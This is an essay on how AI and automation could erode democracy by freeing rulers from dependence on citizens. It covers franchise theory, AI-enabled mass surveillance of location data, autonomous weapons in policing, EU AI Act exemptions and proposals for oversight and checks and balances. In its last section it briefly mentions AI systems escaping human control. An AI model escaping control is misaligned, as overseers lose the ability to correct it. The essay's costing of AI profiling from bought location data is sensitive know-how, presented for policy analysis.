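Poor voters can tax the rich. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that rich elites gave them the vote anyway because they feared revolution. Offering money instead would not have worked, because people had no reason to believe the payments would continue once the threat had passed.

In their model, the poor can revolt successfully only in some years, such as during a crisis. Suppose a poor person earns 10 a year. She would get 16 a year in a democracy that taxed the rich, and 13 after a revolution, which destroys part of the country's wealth. The elite can raise her income to 16 without giving her the vote, but it will do so only in years when the poor could revolt. The table shows what that offer is worth to her in a year when a revolt is possible, if she values next year's income at 90% of this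 year's.

| Chance that a revolt is possible in any later year | Elite's offer, as a steady yearly income | Steady yearly income after a revolution | What the elite has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.1 | 13 | Give her the vote |
| 40% | 12.8 | 13 | Give her the vote |
| 60% | 13.8 | 13 | Pay her |
| 90% | 15.5 | 13 | Pay her |

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, people who can frequently revolt are, surprisingly, less likely to get the vote, because the elite has to keep paying them anyway. They suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state. In 2018 they posted *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction*, so the exact threshold in the original model should be treated with caution.

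If machines could defeat any revolt, the elite in this model would have no reason to offer either money or the vote. The model is less useful for predicting what happens to people who already have the vote, because Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take it away.

Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested the theory on Europe between 1820 and 1938. Nobody can directly measure how much a government fears revolution, so they counted revolutionary events in other countries, which would have frightened rulers and encouraged their opponents. Each additional event was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries, and with a 75% increase in the odds of a major reform, which would raise a yearly chance of 3% to about 5%. Countries that were about to reform anyway might have been more exposed to revolutions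 abroad, but Aidt and Jensen calculate that such hidden differences would have to be implausibly large to explain the result.

This version of the model also includes repression. The elite gives people the vote if crushing a revolt would cost it more than it expects to lose under democracy. If democracy would cost the elite 20 a year, and it values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, its total loss is 200. It will therefore concede the vote if repression costs 250. If machines cut that cost to 50, it will use them to crush the revolt instead.

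The evidence on conscription suggests that people gained the vote because their rulers needed them, while the European evidence suggests that they gained it because they were a threat to their rulers. Both explanations could be true, for different reforms. Replacing people with AI would not, by itself, end the threat they pose.

### Beliefs, wealth and mistakes

Most rulers may never have made a bargain of either kind. *Democracy by mistake* (Treisman 2020) examined every transition to democracy since 1800 and concluded that deliberate choice can explain at most about a third of them. In the rest, rulers were trying to prevent democracy and made mistakes. For example, Chile's dictator Augusto Pinochet held a referendum on his own rule in 1988 because he expected to win.

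Treisman's finding weakens the idea that democracy is a deal between rulers and the people they need. It does less damage to the idea that rulers' dependence on others matters, because a mistake brings down a ruler only if others can take advantage of it. When Pinochet lost, he wanted emergency powers, but the other military commanders refused to grant them. A ruler whose machines obeyed him could have made the same mistake and stayed in power.

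Acemoglu and Robinson consider three other explanations for the spread of the vote: the elite's values changed, rival parties in the elite wanted new supporters, or the middle class pushed for reform. They think all three contributed, especially to votes for women, but that the threat of revolution was the main reason poor men got the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Changed beliefs might outlast the conditions that produced them. People who have grown up voting tend to regard it as a right, so rulers who abolished it would still face hostile opinion, in Hume's sense. But if the rulers no longer needed those people, public opinion would matter only as long as people could act on it.

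Wealth is another possible protection. In 1997 the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported that no democracy richer than Argentina was in 1975 had ever collapsed. Thailand, where the army seized power in 2014, is a later exception, but rich democracies remain much safer than poor ones. If wealth itself protects them, AI could make them safer still by making them richer. However, nearly all rich democracies became rich through their people's work, so we can't tell from their history whether the wealth or the work protected them. The Gulf's oil states, whose wealth comes from oil rather than their people's work, are not democracies.

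In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) draws on Acemoglu and Robinson's theory to argue that democracy may not last. States have existed for about 5,000 years, but democracy has been common for only about 200. In farming societies, the elite owned land, which the poor could easily divide among themselves, so the elite had good reason to fear giving them the vote. Industry made democracy less threatening to the rich, because a car factory is hard to divide up, its owners can build the next one elsewhere, and they benefit when the state educates their workers. Industry also made refusing the vote more dangerous, because it brought workers together in cities and helped states recruit mass armies.

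Garfinkel thinks automation would reverse both changes. Strikes and refusing conscription would achieve nothing, and machines could suppress protests. The elite would also have more to lose from democracy, since voters without jobs might demand much of the elite's income and could take it without disrupting production. But the elite may have less to lose than he suggests. As the earlier example of transfers showed, owners in a very rich automated economy could support everyone generously with a small share of their income, though much would depend on whether voters settled for that.

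Garfinkel estimates a roughly four in five chance that a much smaller share of people will live in proper democracies a thousand years from now, if people and states still exist. A reader objected that he had not counted how many centuries-long trends reversed and how many lasted, and suggested staying closer to 50% until someone had. Garfinkel mentions two that have lasted far longer than two centuries, the spread of Christianity and the spread of Islam. His historical argument mostly shows how little anyone can infer from 200 years of democracy, so his case depends on the economic argument.

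### Rights that rely on costly enforcement

Constitutions give people rights against the state, but much of their freedom has also come from the state's lack of time and staff. In a 2012 case about a tracking device on a suspect's car, US Supreme Court Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were practical. Following someone for weeks took a large team, so the police seldom did it, and legislators had little reason to forbid it.

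Location data show what can happen when this practical protection disappears. Many phone apps record where their users go, and data brokers sell the records. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week of someone's past locations from a phone company. Some government agencies kept buying similar records from brokers without a warrant, reasoning that the ruling did not apply to data anyone could buy.

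Suppose a police force buys a year of location records for a million phones, without names. At ten stops a day, each phone has 3,650 stops. In an hour, an analyst could work out who owns one phone from where it is at night, and learn that the owner visits a cancer clinic and a union office. Doing this for every phone would take a million hours, or about 500 analysts working for a year, and would cost $50 million at $50 an hour. So the police look up a few dozen suspects, and the other records harm almost nobody.

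A language model might need 15 tokens to read each stop, or 55 billion for all the phones. At $1 per million tokens, the lowest price used earlier for surveillance, this costs about $55,000. The police now have a short biography of nearly everyone in the city, drawn from the same records they held before and under the same law.

Ordinary software could already list every phone that was at a protest. A language model could also interpret patterns in the data, such as the same six people meeting in a different flat every Thursday and one of them starting to see a lawyer. Some of its inferences would be wrong, but the people concerned would probably never find out about them or the search, so they could hardly challenge it in court.

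Even if someone wins in court, other people have to carry out the judge's order. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a school that a federal court had ordered to admit them. President Eisenhower took command of the guard and sent in paratroopers, and the guardsmen later protected the students they had turned away. Neither the judge nor the students could have forced the president or the soldiers to enforce the order. It took effect because the president backed it and the soldiers accepted his authority over the governor's.

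Judges can also fine or jail officials who defy them, which gives thousands of officials a personal reason to ask whether an order is legal. If software did their work, only the few people directing it would face that risk, and a president could pardon them for criminal contempt of court, as Donald Trump pardoned the Arizona sheriff Joe Arpaio in 2017.

In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher (2025) concludes that new laws won't be enough. He expects that a government run with superintelligent AI would be too strong to control unless those who oversee it also become stronger. He wants a system that would survive even if voters elected a would-be tyrant.

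### When citizens have AI too

The people and institutions that hold governments to account will have AI too. Today, most people can't afford a lawyer to fight a wrong tax bill, a local newspaper can't read every contract its city signs, and a parliamentary committee may have a handful of staff to supervise a ministry of thousands. Cheap AI could help all of them. It might help them more than it helps the government, since a shortage of skilled labour has long been one of their main weaknesses.

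Page makes a version of this case, suggesting that AI could fact-check politicians and monitor how they spend public money and which private interests they have ties to. He cites an experiment with about 3,000 participants in which those who used AI to look into political questions learned more and became better at telling true claims from false ones, but gained about as much as people do from an ordinary internet search. This is reassuring about the accuracy of AI, but it doesn't suggest that AI gives voters much power they lacked before.

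His other example is Rosie, a program that Brazilian activists launched in 2016 to examine the expenses of members of parliament. It picks out suspicious claims and publishes them so that anyone can check them. Few volunteers would do this tedious work by hand. But Rosie can do it only because Brazil's parliament publishes its members' expenses. A government that keeps its records secret can stop even the most capable AI from finding anything, while still reading data about its citizens. Publishing a suspicious claim also doesn't recover the money, so voters, prosecutors or the parliament still have to act.

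How much the public gains also depends on how people get access to AI. Suppose a ministry has 1,000 analysts and a newspaper has ten. If AI gives each organization the equivalent of 10,000 more analysts, the ministry's advantage falls from 100:1 to about 1.1:1. If AI makes every analyst ten times as productive, the advantage stays at 100:1. If each organization gets as much AI as it can pay for, the ministry's advantage may grow.

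Having AI as good as the government's helps citizens most in disputes decided by arguments and evidence, such as a tax appeal before an honest judge. It helps much less when the government can arrest them. An organiser might have an excellent AI adviser on her phone, but it can't stop a drone or open a cell door, and the police can take the phone. AI could help citizens organise so that their numbers give them power, as long as they can communicate without the government listening.

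AI in citizens' hands therefore protects an open society better than it protects people who already live under an autocrat, because courts, elections and a free press give people ways to use what they learn. Page adds that the AI has to serve the individual who uses it, and he relies on competition and transparency to stop AI companies from slanting what it tells people. Fisher wants legislatures and courts to use AI to check on government, with humans still in charge. But even a committee with a superb AI needs the ministry's files, and a government can refuse to hand them over as easily as it could if the committee had no AI.

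### Keeping armed machines out of policing

In June 2026, Amodei proposed several laws, including a ban on fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, for police as well as soldiers. Existing law covers only part of what this ban would. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally stops the federal government from using the army to enforce the law, but the Insurrection Act lets the president do so in some emergencies. Neither law was written with autonomous weapons in mind, and neither controls what a city's police may buy. In 2022, San Francisco's elected supervisors voted to let police use remote-controlled robots to kill people in extreme situations, then reversed the vote a week later after protests.

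The ban would not cover remote-controlled machines like San Francisco's, which could do much of what a ruler would want from autonomous ones. The army would also still own autonomous weapons for foreign wars, which Amodei accepts, and a president ready to seize power could order their use at home. Before that point, a ban would still help by stopping police forces from building up stocks of such weapons for ordinary reasons. Anyone who ordered, tested or stored them for domestic use would be breaking the law long before a crisis.

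Amodei wants rules that give courts and legislators oversight of the autonomous weapons the army does have, possibly through an off switch. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons is department policy, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Talks on autonomous weapons began at the United Nations in 2014 and had produced no binding treaty by the start of 2026. The talks concern war, so a treaty might not limit what governments do to their own people.

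Commanders would object that an enemy might hack the off switch, or that a judge might use it in the middle of a battle. And in a coup, the judges would have to understand what was happening, agree and act within hours, perhaps with soldiers at the door. It might be safer to design weapons that don't work inside the country unless a court and a legislative committee have both approved their use. Plotters would then have to win over both bodies, whereas with an off switch they would only have to delay the judges. But this works only if the plotters don't control the engineers who could remove the restriction.

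### Bought data and advice from AI

In April 2024, the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant or other legal order to get. The Senate never passed it, and in June 2026 Amodei described the loophole as still open.

Police argue that a ban on buying location data would stop them from using information that any advertiser can buy, even when they need it to find a kidnapper. Letting them obtain a particular suspect's data with a warrant would answer much of this objection. It is harder to write a ban without loopholes. A broker might sell the police a list of likely protest organisers without selling them the data behind it, and a state with enough cameras and number-plate readers can collect location data itself. Limiting how long anyone may keep location data would protect people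 more, but it would also affect many ordinary businesses.

Amodei also proposes that people facing legal or regulatory action should have access to AI at least as capable as whatever the government uses against them. He suggests basing this on due process, on the law governing federal agencies, or on the Sixth Amendment's right to a lawyer. The Sixth Amendment applies only to criminal cases, so it does not help someone when an automated system claims they must repay a welfare payment. AI advice might help most in such cases, since they are numerous and few of the people involved can afford lawyers.

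The rule could be difficult to apply when the government uses a secret model. The government would have to either give the defendant an equally good one or stop using its own. Equal advice would also be of limited use without access to the same evidence, so people would need a right to see the data behind an accusation. And they would have to be sure that their adviser wasn't passing information to the government, which would require a model that the government doesn't control and the same confidentiality that they have with a human lawyer.

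### Europe's bans and their exemption

The European Union has gone further than the United States in banning particular uses of AI. Since February 2025 its AI Act has prohibited systems that score people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, predictions based only on profiling that someone will commit a crime, and facial-recognition databases built by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes, and even then they normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority first.

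But the Act doesn't apply to AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Under the EU's treaties, national security is the responsibility of each member state, so the governments were unlikely to accept the Act without this exemption. The exemption can cover the most dangerous uses, because a ruler who wants to watch his opponents can call them a threat to national security. National constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply, but they rely on courts that he may be trying to control.

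Hungary tested these limits in 2025. In March its parliament passed a law that the government used to ban the Budapest Pride march. The law also let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended banned events, which critics argued violated the AI Act. In June a huge crowd marched anyway, and the police later said that they would not penalise the participants. The size of the crowd and the election due the following year probably protected the marchers more than the Act, which had not stopped Hungary from passing the law.

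### Suppliers and overseers

Independent suppliers could refuse to help a government abuse its power, as Anthropic tried to do in its dispute with the Pentagon. However, governments can pressure companies in many ways, and some proposed protections against other dangers would give them more. Amodei, for example, wants the US government to be able to block AI models that create unacceptable risks, but a president could use this power to punish a company that refused to build a surveillance system. Amodei recognises this danger and would limit the power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also wants safeguards against political favouritism, and outside experts to assess the models.

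Companies need oversight too. Amodei mentions Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, and says the industry should go further. A company can be tempted to weaken overseers it created, so outsiders have good reason to want legal requirements as well.

Overseers within the government are less independent when they can easily be dismissed. The United States has a Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to review how the government's counterterrorism work affects people's rights. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed three of its members, which left it with too few to take formal decisions. An overseer that reports to the legislature would be harder for a president to dismiss, but would offer little protection if his party controlled the legislature and did what he wanted.

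### A balance of powers

Ball doesn't think spreading AI as widely as possible is the best protection against concentrated power. He doesn't want any malicious individual to be able to harm thousands or millions of people easily, and he points out that decentralisation would not stop AI systems from escaping human control. He also doesn't want one company, or a few, to control the economy. He wants a balance in which no person or small group can dominate the rest.

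Ball takes this idea from the founders of the United States, who tried to set ambitious people against one another so that none could become too powerful. He quotes James Madison's doubt that "parchment barriers" could hold back people who want power. On this view, a ban on autonomous weapons works only to the extent that courts, legislators and rival institutions are able and willing to enforce it.

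Ball's principles show how difficult the balance would be. He wants people to be free to use AI anonymously in many situations, but he also wants every high-stakes AI action to be traceable to a responsible person or organisation. He accepts some loss of security and economic growth to protect individual autonomy, and would limit collective controls to a few serious risks. He admits that these principles conflict, and doesn't yet explain in his post how to resolve this.

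A balance between powerful institutions may also leave out the public. A president, a few AI companies and the army could keep one another in check and still agree to ignore everyone else, much as medieval kings and barons limited each other's power while most peasants had no say. People who had lost their work to machines would need another source of influence, such as secure votes or part ownership of the AI economy.

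The law can also require people's agreement when the government no longer needs them to do the work. Juries are an old example. Prosecutors in the United States could now ask a model to assess the evidence in seconds, but they still need a grand jury of ordinary citizens to approve a serious federal charge, and grand jurors refused to approve the new charges against Letitia James. Legislatures could similarly require a panel of citizens to consent before the government uses armed machines within the country or searches the whole population's data. A ruler could try to abolish the panels, but soldiers, officials and taxpayers would have a chance to stop him while he still depended on them.
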